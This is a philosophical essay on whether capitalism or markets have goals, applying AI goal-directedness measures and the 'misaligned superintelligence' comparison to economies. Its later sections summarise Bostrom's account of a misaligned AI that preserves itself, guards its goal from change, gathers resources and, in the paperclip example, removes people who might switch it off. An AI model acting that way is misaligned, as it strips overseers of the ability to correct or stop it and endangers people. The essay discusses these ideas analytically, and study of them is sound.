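Nick Land, the British philosopher from whom Andreessen borrowed the idea of the techno-capital machine, says outright that capital has a purpose. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he describes a loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other without limit. He writes that the loop "grows in order to grow" and that its "only purpose is itself". He sees humanity as its temporary host. His earlier essay *Teleoplexy* connects this acceleration to saving. People divert resources from consumption into better equipment, and the equipment yields more output, some of which they can save in turn.

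Land describes capital as a positive feedback loop, in which each change produces more change in the same direction, and contrasts it with a thermostat's negative feedback. But a purpose, as Rosenblueth and colleagues defined it, needs some condition to steer towards, and a runaway process has none. A forest fire grows because its heat dries the nearest trees, which then burn and dry the trees beyond them. Saying that the fire grows in order to grow adds nothing to this explanation.

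Growth can still be a goal. A company that plans to grow by 10 per cent a year might notice in June that it is behind and open two more shops to catch up. Land doesn't identify anything that compares the growth of the whole economy with a target and corrects a shortfall in this way.

Land also makes a stranger claim about time. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, explains that Land imagines a "Capital-AI" which does not yet fully exist but already influences the present by selecting the paths through which it will emerge. Taken literally, this puts an effect before its cause. Land's notion of "hyperstition", a fiction that helps to make itself true, allows a more sober version. Suppose investors believe that robots will run most warehouses in ten years. They put money into robot makers, the robots improve, and warehouses buy them. The belief helped to produce the robots and came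 before them, so the cause still precedes the effect. The investors could also have been wrong and lost their money.

Tyler objects that Land turns a historical tendency into an agent and so leaves out labour, law and colonial violence. Land's term "teleonomy", as Tyler explains it, refers to systems that behave as if they had goals without needing conscious intentions. If capital is teleonomic in this sense, much of Land's description still holds. But an account of positive feedback does not show that capital's purpose is itself, so that claim needs a further argument.

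### A goal but no subject

Elster wrote that history, for Marx as for Hegel, was "a process that had goal but no subject". He considered this incoherent, a half-way house between religion and science. A religious theory can say that history has a goal because God intends one, and a secular theory can explain events by causes and people's intentions, but Marx's theory, on Elster's reading, gives history a goal that nobody holds.

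Elster made this objection about history, but it also applies to capital. If accumulation is a goal, something must be aiming at it. Postone's answer is that capital itself is the subject. Elster would reply that this is methodological collectivism, the belief that wholes such as capital or the state come before individuals in explanation. He wanted social scientists to explain people's actions by their desires and beliefs, then explain large-scale patterns by how those actions combine.

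Elster also criticised functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by the effects it has. Some Marxists say that schools take the form they do because they turn children into docile workers. Even if schools do have this effect and employers benefit, the benefit explains the form schools take only if it helps to keep them that way, perhaps because employers lobby for strict discipline and governments listen. Elster accepted functional explanation when somebody could describe such a mechanism, but he thought that most social scientists, Marxist or not, pointed to a benefit without describing one.

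"Firms reinvest because reinvestment enlarges capital" is a functional explanation. It is defensible if firms that reinvest outgrow the others, so that market selection makes reinvestment common, or if the circle Mau describes keeps workers dependent and profits high enough to reinvest. Either mechanism would answer Elster's objection. But each would show at most that reinvestment has a function, and something can have a function without having a goal, as a zebra's stripes do.

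The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Elster asked for too much. He set out the basic argument in a 1980 letter to The New York Review of Books answering similar doubts from Peter Singer. Before Charles Darwin, naturalists already believed that animals have useful features because those features are useful. Darwin vindicated their explanation by discovering how this comes about. Cohen argued that Marx's explanations might likewise be sound, even though Marx had not described the mechanisms behind them.

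Singer replied that Darwin had made talk of usefulness unnecessary. Once we know how neck length affected the survival and reproduction of earlier giraffes, "value to the species" adds nothing to the explanation. If the same is true of economies, then once we can explain how profitable firms expand, we don't need to add that they do so for the sake of capital.

Cohen may have been right that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing its mechanism. But his defence doesn't support the view that capital has a purpose. He argued that the naturalists could explain features by their usefulness without believing in design or purpose, and he wanted to read Marx the same way. According to Alan Ryan's *Can Marxism be rescued?* in the London Review of Books, Cohen later came to agree with Elster that Marx's functional explanations of social change are indefensible.

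The philosophers Andrew Levine and Elliott Sober and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright attacked Elster's individualism instead. Greg's Philosophy Blog (2012) summarises their argument with two examples. Water is always H₂O, so a chemist can replace one term with the other. Biological fitness has no such equivalent, because a long neck makes a giraffe fit, while a sticky tongue makes a frog fit. Levine, Sober and Wright held that social facts are like fitness. Capital accumulation may consist of a railway laying track, a farmer digging a well or a software company hiring programmers, and no single description of what individuals do covers all of these.

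In *Interrogations #5*, notes written for a seminar on the argument, Nichter (2004) objected that a reduction could in principle replace "accumulation" with an enormously long list of alternatives, such as somebody laying track or somebody digging a well. That is true, but Levine, Sober and Wright have the better case on this point, because Dennett's Martians could also produce such a list and still miss the pattern that makes the items belong together.

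Accumulation could be real and irreducible without being an aim. Fitness, for example, can't be reduced to any one physical feature, and it helps to explain which animals leave descendants, but it has no goal. Levine, Sober and Wright agreed with Elster that social scientists should work out how individuals bring about large-scale patterns.

Some Marxists still regard Elster's individualism as mere prejudice, and Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) calls it a dogma. Ernest Mandel, a Marxist economist, was nearly as hostile, but he agreed with Elster that there is no "capital" with a logic of its own apart from all the people concerned with it. He thought Elster had missed how far circumstances determine which of their many motives people act on.

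Mandel uses wages as an example. An employer may care about public health, total demand or her workers' spiritual welfare, but while rivals are undercutting her prices, she has to treat wages as a cost and keep them down, or accept bankruptcy. In a boom, a large firm may start to see wages as spending power for its own products, as Henry Ford did. When profits are under pressure, the same firm cuts wages again, even with the same people in charge. On this account, the pressure towards profit is real and outside any one person's control, but it is not the aim of any person or thing.

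### Where the profit goes

Marx's circuit can repeat without growth in capital. Suppose three merchants each start with £100 and make 10 per cent on every round of buying and selling, but differ in how much of the profit they reinvest.

| Share of profit reinvested | Capital after ten rounds | Total spent by the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| All | £259 | £0 |
| Half | £163 | £63 |
| None | £100 | £100 |

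All three merchants seek profit and carry out M–C–M′ ten times, but only the first two accumulate. Mandel wrote that money cannot grow in value without at least partial reinvestment, but the third merchant turns £100 into £110 every time. Reinvestment is necessary only for each round to be larger than the last. Marx knew this, and he gave a chapter of *Capital* to the case in which capitalists consume all their profit, which he called simple reproduction. So evidence that firms pursue profit is not by itself evidence that anything pursues accumulation.

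Companies often return large sums to their owners. In 2021, Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares, more than its profit of about $39 billion that year. Gormsen and Huber also present evidence that firms left worthwhile projects undone. Neither the payouts nor this evidence fits the view that a firm expands whenever it profitably can.

But money that leaves one company may end up in another. A shareholder who sells shares back to Meta might spend the proceeds on a holiday or invest them in a new battery maker. If she buys existing shares in a different company, the money passes to another seller, who can also spend or invest it. So capital can accumulate rapidly in the economy as a whole even when one company has a high payout, and the payout could speed up accumulation if the money moves to firms with better projects.

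Investment as a share of national output avoids this difficulty, but it does not show how much profit is reinvested. In recent years the share has been roughly a fifth in the United States and roughly two fifths in China. These figures include houses, roads and other public works as well as private firms' factories and software, and a large part of the total only replaces things that have worn out. Suppose a country produces €100 billion, of which €40 billion is profit before allowing for wear and tear, and invests €20 billion. If €15 billion of that investment replaces old equipment, capital grows by €5 billion out of €25 billion in profit after wear and tear, so a fifth of profit is reinvested. If replacement takes only €10 billion, capital grows by €10 billion out of €30 billion, so a third of profit is reinvested, although investment is still 20 per cent of output.

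We also can't tell from a high share whose aim it serves. The Soviet Union invested heavily under a state plan, with hardly any private owners of capital, and the government decides a good deal of investment in China. If accumulation were the special aim of capital, we would expect the countries with the freest capital to accumulate fastest. Comparing China with the United States doesn't support that, though China, as the poorer country, also has more left to build.

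Keynes pointed out that when people are unsure about the future, many would rather keep their profits in money, or in something they can quickly sell, than in a share in a half-built factory. In Marx's terms, they stop at M. The owner of a cotton business who keeps £110 in the bank because she expects a slump is seeking safety rather than growth, which may be sensible and does not make her a miser. If many owners do this at once, spending falls and firms lay people off, which reduces demand further. Elster cites Keynes for the point that individually rational responses by firms can leave them all worse off.

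These owners are often only waiting for a better moment to invest, so someone could argue that capital still aims to accumulate. But this aim would then predict that owners invest when they are confident and hoard when they are afraid, which we could already predict from their own hopes and fears.

Investment figures could be stronger evidence of a goal if they showed accumulation getting around an obstacle. Mandel's history of early capitalism describes one such obstacle, confiscation. He rejected Weber's question about where the motive to reinvest came from, because merchants and bankers in many civilisations had been reinvesting their profits for thousands of years. Their problem was that rulers seized fortunes that became too visible. In the fifteenth century the French crown could still ruin Jacques Coeur, the banker who had financed its wars. Owners who feared the same treatment hid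 part of their wealth, bought land or declined to reinvest, so accumulation was repeatedly interrupted. By the sixteenth century, the emperor Charles V could no longer seize the property of the Antwerp and German bankers who paid for his wars, and reinvestment could become continuous.

In Mandel's account, the motive to accumulate was always there, but the balance of power between rulers and the owners of money changed. While confiscation was a serious threat, the owners gave up some accumulation for another aim, keeping what they had, rather than finding another way to accumulate.

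## Can measures of goal-directedness built for AI be applied to markets?

So far, deciding whether a system gets round obstacles to reach a goal has required judgement. AI safety researchers have tried to replace that judgement with calculation, because they worry that an AI system might come to pursue a goal nobody gave it. One method scores how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. Another tests whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Both draw on Dennett's intentional stance. Their inventors used imaginary mice as examples, but nothing in the mathematics rules out applying the methods to a market.

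### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In its example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

To calculate the score, one first picks a candidate goal and assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

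MacDermott and colleagues then work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of skill. A perfect mouse always goes towards the cheese, and one with no skill moves at random. For each success rate in between, they use the most random (highest-entropy) behaviour that achieves it, because anything less random would assume something extra about the mouse. When the mouse makes a single choice, the probability of each move is proportional to *e*^(*βu*), where *u* is the move's expected utility and *β* measures how strongly the goal governs the choice. At *β* = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows it approaches perfection.

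The third step is to find the *β* that best predicts the actual mouse. A prediction's quality is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each move the mouse made. Here the best model gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 80 per cent, and its quality is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The quality of random guessing is ln ½, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two moves.

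The general formula is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln *p*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *p*(*d* | *s*) is the probability of move *d* in situation *s* under a noisy pursuit of the goal, and *n* is the number of moves available. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, E averages over what the system actually does, and "max" selects the noisy pursuit that best predicts the system's moves. The result is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

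Multiplying every utility by ten leaves the score unchanged, which is useful because utilities have no natural unit. The score is also zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. Umbrella prices may rise whenever rain is coming, but the higher prices don't cause the rain, so rain scores zero as a goal of the umbrella market.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the score in CliffWorld, a simulated grid where a program has to reach a target without falling off a cliff while wind pushes it off course. The program's score fell towards zero as they made it move at random more often. In another experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to three, and the score for programs that played as well as possible fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More ways of behaving will reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

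The score for the best-fitting goal of any kind stayed between 32 and 36, however. The programs always headed for the nearest part of the enlarged target, so they seemed to be aiming only at that part.

If an economy with secure property rights and a steady supply of inventions would grow almost regardless of how its firms behave, its growth is weak evidence that anything in it aims at growth. Even if growth scores well on a measure of goal-directedness, a narrower goal, such as higher returns for present shareholders, may fit the same behaviour better.

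### A price that usually clears the market

In an invented example, an observer at a fish market records each morning whether buyers want more or less fish than the sellers have, and whether the price then rises or falls. A rise during a shortage or a fall during a glut brings the market closer to clearing. Suppose the price moves towards clearing 90 per cent of the time, and each move towards clearing counts as +1 and each move away as −1.

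The best noisy pursuit of clearing gives the right move a 90 per cent probability. Its quality is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. The market therefore scores ln 2 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats, which is nearly twice the mouse's score.

The pattern in these prices is also real by Dennett's definition, because it allows a shorter description than listing every move. Listing 900 price moves one by one takes 900 bits, but someone who knows which days had a shortage, and that the price tends towards the market-clearing level, can record them in about 420.

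But a thermostat that makes the right choice 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37. The lake that always returns to its usual level would score 0.69, more than the market or the mouse. The score measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does, but not whether it predicts better than other explanations. One could predict the fish price just as well by assuming that buyers who go home without fish offer more the next day and that sellers with unsold fish ask for less. A good score therefore shows that the price isn't random, but leaves open whether the market has a goal.

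The score is more useful for comparing goals. Suppose the same price moves raise the sellers' total profit only half the time, again with equal stakes. Then even the best model of the market as noisily pursuing profit predicts those moves no better than guessing, so profit scores zero. It would be wrong to claim that this market pursued profit, even if every seller in it pursued profit.

If the moves lowered total profit 90 per cent of the time, profit would still score 0.37, because the formula gives the same score for reliably missing a goal as for reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign in such cases. One should do so with markets, since competition among cake makers drove their combined profit to zero.

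The choice of variables can also produce a meaningless score. For example, a price that rises every day has the highest possible score for the goal of rising. Avoiding this requires a goal that concerns the price's effects rather than the price itself.

The score also can't easily distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, some goal concerning the nearer outcome fits its behaviour at least as well as any goal concerning the distant one. So if firms affect the capital stock of 2040 only through the profits they make before then, the claim that they pursue accumulation can never score higher than every claim about those profits. Marx's merchant, who wants profit in order to make more profit, would look the same as one who simply wants profit.

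Finally, a researcher has to know what would have happened if the system had behaved differently, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that observation alone can't show this. An economist who knows how much fish people buy at each price can work out how a different price would have changed the shortage, but nobody can rerun the world economy with firms that behave differently.

### Would the price move differently if its effects changed?

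A score describes how a system behaves under the observed conditions, but James's contrast between Romeo and the iron filings depended on what each would do if conditions changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe holds back the water as well as a valve would, but it would not adjust if somebody widened the pipe. A firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

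Kenton and colleagues also use the example of a mouse, this time on ice. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse goes the way it intends 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. It therefore finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it heads right and 30 per cent if it heads left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, a mouse that has learned this should head left to end up on the right. If it keeps heading right no matter how long it has had to learn, it isn't choosing its direction to get the cheese.

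Unlike the score, this test can separate the mouse's ends from its means, using two further checks. In the first, an experimenter would carry the mouse to a random square whatever it did. If moving the cheese still changed the mouse's behaviour, the change couldn't be for the sake of getting the cheese, since the mouse's choices would no longer affect that. In the second, the experimenter would make the mouse's position irrelevant to getting the cheese. If the mouse then ignored how slippery the ice was, it had wanted to reach the right-hand square only as a means of getting the cheese.

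A thermostat alone is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, because if somebody replaced the boiler with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. In their view, simple devices often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

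Applying the test to a market requires specifying what the market decides. A baker decides what to charge for a loaf, but the price of wheat results from thousands of offers. One can still treat that price as the market's decision and ask whether the price would move differently if its effects changed.

The economy of Anna and Ben, who trade bread for wine, is a convenient case because raising the price of bread increases the shortage of bread, the reverse of the usual effect. As the price of a loaf rises from 1.5 bottles of wine to 2, the shortage grows from about 0.4 of a loaf to 0.6. A system that was trying to end the shortage would lower the price. In the model the price rises, as it would in any other shortage, because a buyer who can't get enough bread offers more for it, regardless of the effect on the total shortage.

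Economists assume in this model that shortages raise prices, so it can't show what an actual market would do. But the reason for the assumption, that each buyer looks after herself, also holds in actual markets.

Alternatively, one could treat the number of loaves that a city's bakers produce as the market's decision. That number depends on what bakers earn, and relieving a shortage is usually a side effect. Bakers do bake more in a shortage, as we would expect if the market aimed to relieve it. But they would still bake the extra loaves if a foreign buyer took them all at €2 each, which would not help the city. They would stop if the council confiscated the money from selling the extra loaves, even if those loaves would feed the city.

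Someone who believes markets are agents could use one result from Kenton and colleagues. It concerns a common design for learning programs, in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" picks the action the critic rates highest. A detailed description of such a program contains two agents. The actor aims at high ratings from the critic, the critic aims at accurate predictions, and neither aims at reward. A coarser description, which includes only the action, its effects and the reward, contains a single agent that aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

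By the same reasoning, a market could be one agent in a coarse description even though a detailed description contains only traders. But the market, described coarsely, still has to pass the test. The learning program passes because, taken as a whole and allowed to keep learning, it would choose different actions if they brought more reward. The bakers' total output doesn't respond in this way to the city's need for bread, no matter how coarsely we describe the bakers.

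MacDermott and colleagues object that the test gives different answers for essentially the same mouse, depending on which variables the researcher labels as "mechanisms", the settings that govern how one thing affects another. It also answers only yes or no, whereas goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. The proof that it correctly identifies agents assumes that they always choose the best available action. Some firms may not, as the uniform prices of American retail chains suggest.

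### How landlords responded to rent control

Adam Smith wrote of an "invisible hand" that leads people who seek their own gain to promote an end they did not intend. Someone who suspects that the market itself is an agent can point to how it responds to obstacles. If a government caps a price, people queue, quality falls and some buyers pay bribes. If it bans a trade, the goods travel through intermediaries. If a currency collapses, people exchange goods, favours or foreign money instead. The response varies with the obstacle, trade revives after a disruption, and contracts and stocks of goods carry the effects of past dealings forward. We would readily call an animal an agent if it avoided obstacles and recovered this well, without asking whether it had formed a plan.

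A change in San Francisco's rent control law allows a careful test of this argument, because it put an obstacle in front of some landlords and spared others who owned similar buildings. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) studied its effects in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*. In 1979 the city limited rent increases in existing buildings, but exempted those with up to four flats if the owner lived there. Voters narrowly abolished this exemption in 1994, so the limits then applied to small buildings from 1979 or earlier, but not to newer ones. Landlords could raise a sitting tenant's rent each year by only 60 per cent of inflation, or 1.8 per cent if inflation was 3 per cent.

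Diamond and colleagues compared small buildings constructed from 1900 to 1979 with ones constructed from 1980 to 1990 in the same postal districts. They tracked tenants through address histories and buildings through property records.

Between five and ten years after the vote, tenants in the controlled buildings were 3.5 percentage points more likely to still live at their old address than tenants in the uncontrolled buildings, of whom only 18 per cent did. Many of those who stayed would otherwise have left the city.

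Some landlords, meanwhile, avoided rent control by converting or replacing their buildings. Landlords were 8 percentage points more likely to convert a building into flats for owner-occupiers if it was controlled. The number of renters in the controlled buildings fell by 15 per cent of its 1994 level, relative to the comparison group. The number with rent control fell further, by 25 per cent, because some landlords replaced old buildings with new ones, which were exempt. The resulting housing attracted people with incomes at least 18 per cent higher. Diamond and colleagues conclude that the loss of rented housing "likely" raised rents across the city, and in the working-paper version they put the increase at 5.1 per cent.

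This does look like a system that reaches its goal by another route, but it is hard to say what the goal was. It wasn't to clear the market for rented flats, since there were fewer to rent afterwards. Housing whoever would pay most fits better, and so does earning landlords a high return. But the law largely blocked even these goals, since about three quarters of the renters otherwise expected in the controlled buildings were still there and still had rent control.

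The landlords' own interests explain the same events. An owner who could earn more by selling to owner-occupiers had a reason to do so, whatever other owners did. To show that the market had a further goal, one would need evidence that these separate interests don't explain.

A second study makes that harder. Diamond, McQuade and Qian, in *Who Pays for Rent Control?*, separated buildings that companies owned at the end of 1993 from those that individuals owned. In the years after 2006, the two groups looked very different:

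| Effect of rent control | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Renters with rent control | −64% | −14% |
| Renters in redeveloped buildings | +20% | +3% |
| Chance of conversion to owner-occupied flats | +4 points | +8 points |

The first two rows are percentages of each building's average population in the early 1990s. The estimates have wide margins of error, especially those for companies, which owned under a tenth of the buildings.

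Diamond and colleagues think that companies avoided the law more often than individuals did because they had easier access to money. Companies made far more use of redevelopment, the most expensive way to avoid it. Individuals relied more on conversion, probably because the city was more likely to exempt them from its lottery for permission to convert. A goal of the housing market as a whole predicts neither difference. Both can be predicted by adding what each kind of owner could afford and what the rules allowed, but then the market's goal adds nothing to the explanation.

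The gap between companies and individuals also weighs against the idea that capital seeks its return by any available route. A family that couldn't afford to redevelop its building could have sold it to a company that could. Companies had more than a decade to make such purchases, yet buildings that individuals had owned in 1993 remained much more likely to house tenants with rent control. Sitting tenants, taxes or attachment to a family property might have discouraged sales, in which case fairly ordinary obstacles were enough to stop capital from taking that route.

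Without knowing any landlord personally, an official drafting a new law can predict that landlords will look for exempt uses of their buildings. Someone could argue, as Dennett did in answer to his Martians, that a list of each landlord's motives misses this pattern. The pattern is real and useful, but it is in what landlords do, and it exists because so many of them want the same kind of thing.

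One could test the two views against each other in cases where a landlord's interests conflict with those of landlords as a group. Suppose that converting a building would cost its owner $10,000 but, by making rented flats scarcer, would earn the owners of 10,000 other flats $2 each. Landlords as a group would gain a net $10,000. Such conversions should be common if the market pursues landlords' total return, and rare if only the landlords have goals. Diamond and colleagues explain conversions by what the owner stood to gain, and report none of this kind.

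### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Some researchers doubt that any test could settle the matter. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that one can't say whether something is an agent without choosing a frame of reference. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that the facts alone don't settle whether a system meets any of these conditions.

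San Francisco's housing market illustrates all of these problems. The law of 1994 was an obstacle that landlords partly got round if voters are outside the market, but it was one of the market's own actions if voters are part of it, as tenants and owners surely are. The source of an action also depends on whether the model includes rents, buildings or individual landlords, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their test depends on such choices. Any behaviour fits some goal, so a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, is needed to pick out the meaningful ones. A price that rises in every shortage is constantly adapting if any change in the price counts as adaptation, but never adapts if only a change in how the price responds to shortages counts.

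Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Likewise, someone who thinks a market has a goal can say where the market ends and which variables count, and others can then check the claim. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain. By that standard, a frame that includes individual landlords does better in San Francisco than one that includes only the market, because it can explain why companies and families responded differently.

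Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The fish market has the same problem, since its price might tend towards clearing, towards clearing by noon, or towards clearing at a price that covers the sellers' costs. More observations can rule out some of these, but the data will always leave finer distinctions unresolved.

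Another of their arguments is more damaging for markets. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. This dependence is circular, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' method avoids this by treating everything except one decision-maker as background. A real market has thousands of participants who try to anticipate one another. The fish market had a simple score only because the example treated all its buyers and sellers as a single thing that moved the price. It therefore assumed the unity that anyone who believes markets are agents has to prove.

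Their objection about a grid with no cheese is less convincing. They point out that wandering at random there is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, so every behaviour is equally directed at cheese, yet the formula scores every behaviour zero. MacDermott and colleagues say that a score measures evidence, and zero is the right amount when nothing the mouse does could make a difference.

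Looking inside a system for its goal might avoid these problems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained copies of a language model in two ways, grading some on one randomly chosen fragment of each text and others on the whole text. They regard the first kind of training as closer to the pursuit of a distant goal. A separate program learned to tell the copies apart from their internal activity, even when the copies had trained on different problems. Rajcic and Søgaard, however, trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a program that examined the networks' internal settings did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

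It is unclear what one would examine inside a market. A list of every offer to buy or sell fish would show the prices at which people were willing to trade, but not what the market was trying to achieve, if anything.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a measure of goal-directedness can be useful if people state its assumptions and use it in suitable settings. They would rather simulate many interacting agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises, without first deciding who has which goal. Gode and Sunder's trading programs were an early simulation of roughly this kind. Market efficiency fell when the researchers removed the rule that stopped the programs from trading at a loss. It would probably have fallen less if efficiency had been a goal of the market itself.

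López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that persistence and recovery are too easy a test, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a living cell can all maintain or return to a stable pattern. This undermines much of the case for the invisible hand, which relies on how well trade survives disruption. They focus instead on where a system's standards come from. A thermostat's user chooses its temperature, whereas a cell makes and repairs the parts that keep it alive.

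López-Díaz and Gershenson separate goal-directedness from agency. A system is goal-directed if it tends to maintain the conditions for its own survival. It is an agent if it also anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. They developed these ideas for living things and want researchers to test them experimentally at a specified scale, such as a cell or a whole organism.

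If grain traders expect a bad harvest in August, the price may rise in June, and merchants then hold back some of their stock. This makes the market seem to anticipate the harvest, but the traders are the ones anticipating it, and they do so to make money, whether or not that helps the market survive.

A grain market also does not maintain most of what it depends on. It needs courts to enforce contracts, a trusted currency, and roads, most of which governments provide. Someone who follows Nancy Fraser in treating capitalism as a way of organising a whole society could reply that the larger system does maintain its own courts and roads. That would bring it closer to López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard, but the system would then include voters, judges and ministers, many of whom have goals for the economy as a whole and some power to act on them.

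## Does the charge of misaligned superintelligence require capitalism to have goals?

Critics who call capitalism a misaligned superintelligence usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of what such a machine would do. It would preserve itself, protect its goal from change, improve its own thinking and technology, and acquire resources. In a poster for a 2021 conference on AI and ethics, Leggett argued that corporate capitalism already does all of this. The argument comes down to five premises:

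1. Investors, company law and competition favour firms that earn a high return on capital.
2. Firms can often raise their return by doing things that harm people.
3. Firms spend some of their money on weakening the laws that would restrain them.
4. Firms and markets together coordinate production better than any human planner could.
5. The whole that they form has a single goal, a return to capital, and defends it against interference.

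Leggett concludes that a superintelligence with the wrong goal already exists and is almost certainly a threat to humanity's survival.

Only the last premise attributes a goal to capitalism as a whole. The others require people and firms to have goals, and incentives to reward harm. Limited liability, one of Leggett's examples, creates such an incentive because shareholders can lose no more than they put in. Suppose a chemical company with €10 million of capital can run a process that has a 90 per cent chance of earning €3 million and a 10 per cent chance of an accident that does €100 million of damage. The shareholders gain €1.7 million on average, because an accident costs them only their €10 million. When everyone else's losses are included, the process loses €7.3 million on average. Investors who care only about returns will back it, and we can explain why without assuming that the economy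 has a goal of its own.

Leggett overstates the role of company law, since courts rarely punish an honest board for putting something else ahead of profit. But the incentives are real, and even without the last premise they support a serious warning that companies will go on doing harm and resist attempts to stop them. The last premise, that capitalism as a whole aims at a return to capital, adds the prediction that whenever lawmakers block one way of earning that return, the system should find another, even where no particular firm gains by looking for it.

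### Harm without a common aim

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related charge that does not require capitalism as a whole to have a goal. Elon Musk had warned that an AI told to pick strawberries might cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because they already knew of companies that behaved this way. The imaginary AI lacks "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Chiang wrote that the people who run corporations have this ability, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He wanted governments to regulate the technology companies and the companies to rethink how they did business, remedies that would not make much sense if some larger agent were in charge.

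The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted part of the comparison. He described capitalism as a process that optimises for money, as evolution optimises for reproductive fitness and politics for electability. Facebook's employees know that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he objected to using the resemblance to dismiss fears about AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but that does not show nobody will build one. Some of his readers answered that Chiang had been writing about the dangers of capitalism, not about whether AI was safe.

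"Capitalism optimises for money" fairly describes many firms, but it is wrong about an industry like the island's cement makers, whose combined profit shrinks as more of them compete. The comparison with evolution doesn't show that capitalism has a goal either, since selection produces functions rather than aims.

The novelist Charles Stross has called corporations "slow AI". According to one of Alexander's readers, Stross used their history to guess how computer-based AI would develop. The comparison requires corporations to behave in some ways like agents, but it doesn't require the economy around them to do so.

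The American opioid crisis shows how much damage people and firms can do when each follows its own incentives. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an online essay, recounts how Purdue Pharma sold the painkiller OxyContin by playing down the risk of addiction. Doctors kept prescribing it while evidence of the danger grew, and pharmacies kept filling prescriptions for the same patients for years. Consultants at McKinsey proposed that Purdue pay distributors a rebate for every patient who overdosed. Over two decades, hundreds of thousands of Americans died of opioid overdoses. The people and firms involved did not need to conspire, because they could all make money from a drug that customers would buy.

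The essay traces the problem to the difference between what people will pay for and what is good for them. One reader replied that the market had worked as designed and that the fault lay in what consumers wanted. That is too simple, because Purdue's marketing misled the people who wanted the drug. But neither explanation requires the market to have a goal. The same is true of the version of the charge in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which suggests that the real danger may be capitalism rather than AI and quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that rich people will use AI to replace workers. Hinton blames "the capitalist system", but in his example, rich people are the ones who want to replace workers.

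### What a pollution tax changes

Bostrom's best-known example of a misaligned machine is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to get rid of people. No market makes a plan like this. Leggett's nearest equivalent is lobbying, which does protect profits, but firms lobby to protect their own. Suppose a proposed law would cost fifty equal firms €100 million between them, and a campaign costing €5 million would stop it. A planner who cared about the total return to capital would pay for the campaign. But each firm would lose only €2 million from the law, so none will pay for the campaign alone. If the firms form a trade association to share the cost, their managers have solved the problem by organising.

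Lawmakers can also change what a market produces without changing what anybody in it wants. Suppose the island's cement makers are perfectly competitive, so they sell 90 tonnes a day at €10, and that every tonne does €20 of damage to fishing grounds. A tax of €20 a tonne raises the price to €30 and cuts sales to 70 tonnes. Before the tax, the industry behaved as if it were maximising the total surplus of buyers and sellers, which is 90*Q* − *Q*²/2. Afterwards it behaves as if it were maximising

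90*Q* − *Q*²/2 − 20*Q*,

which is the surplus minus the damage to the fishing grounds. That quantity rises from €2,250 a day to €2,450. The as-if objective now includes the fish, although the owners and their customers may care no more about fish than before.

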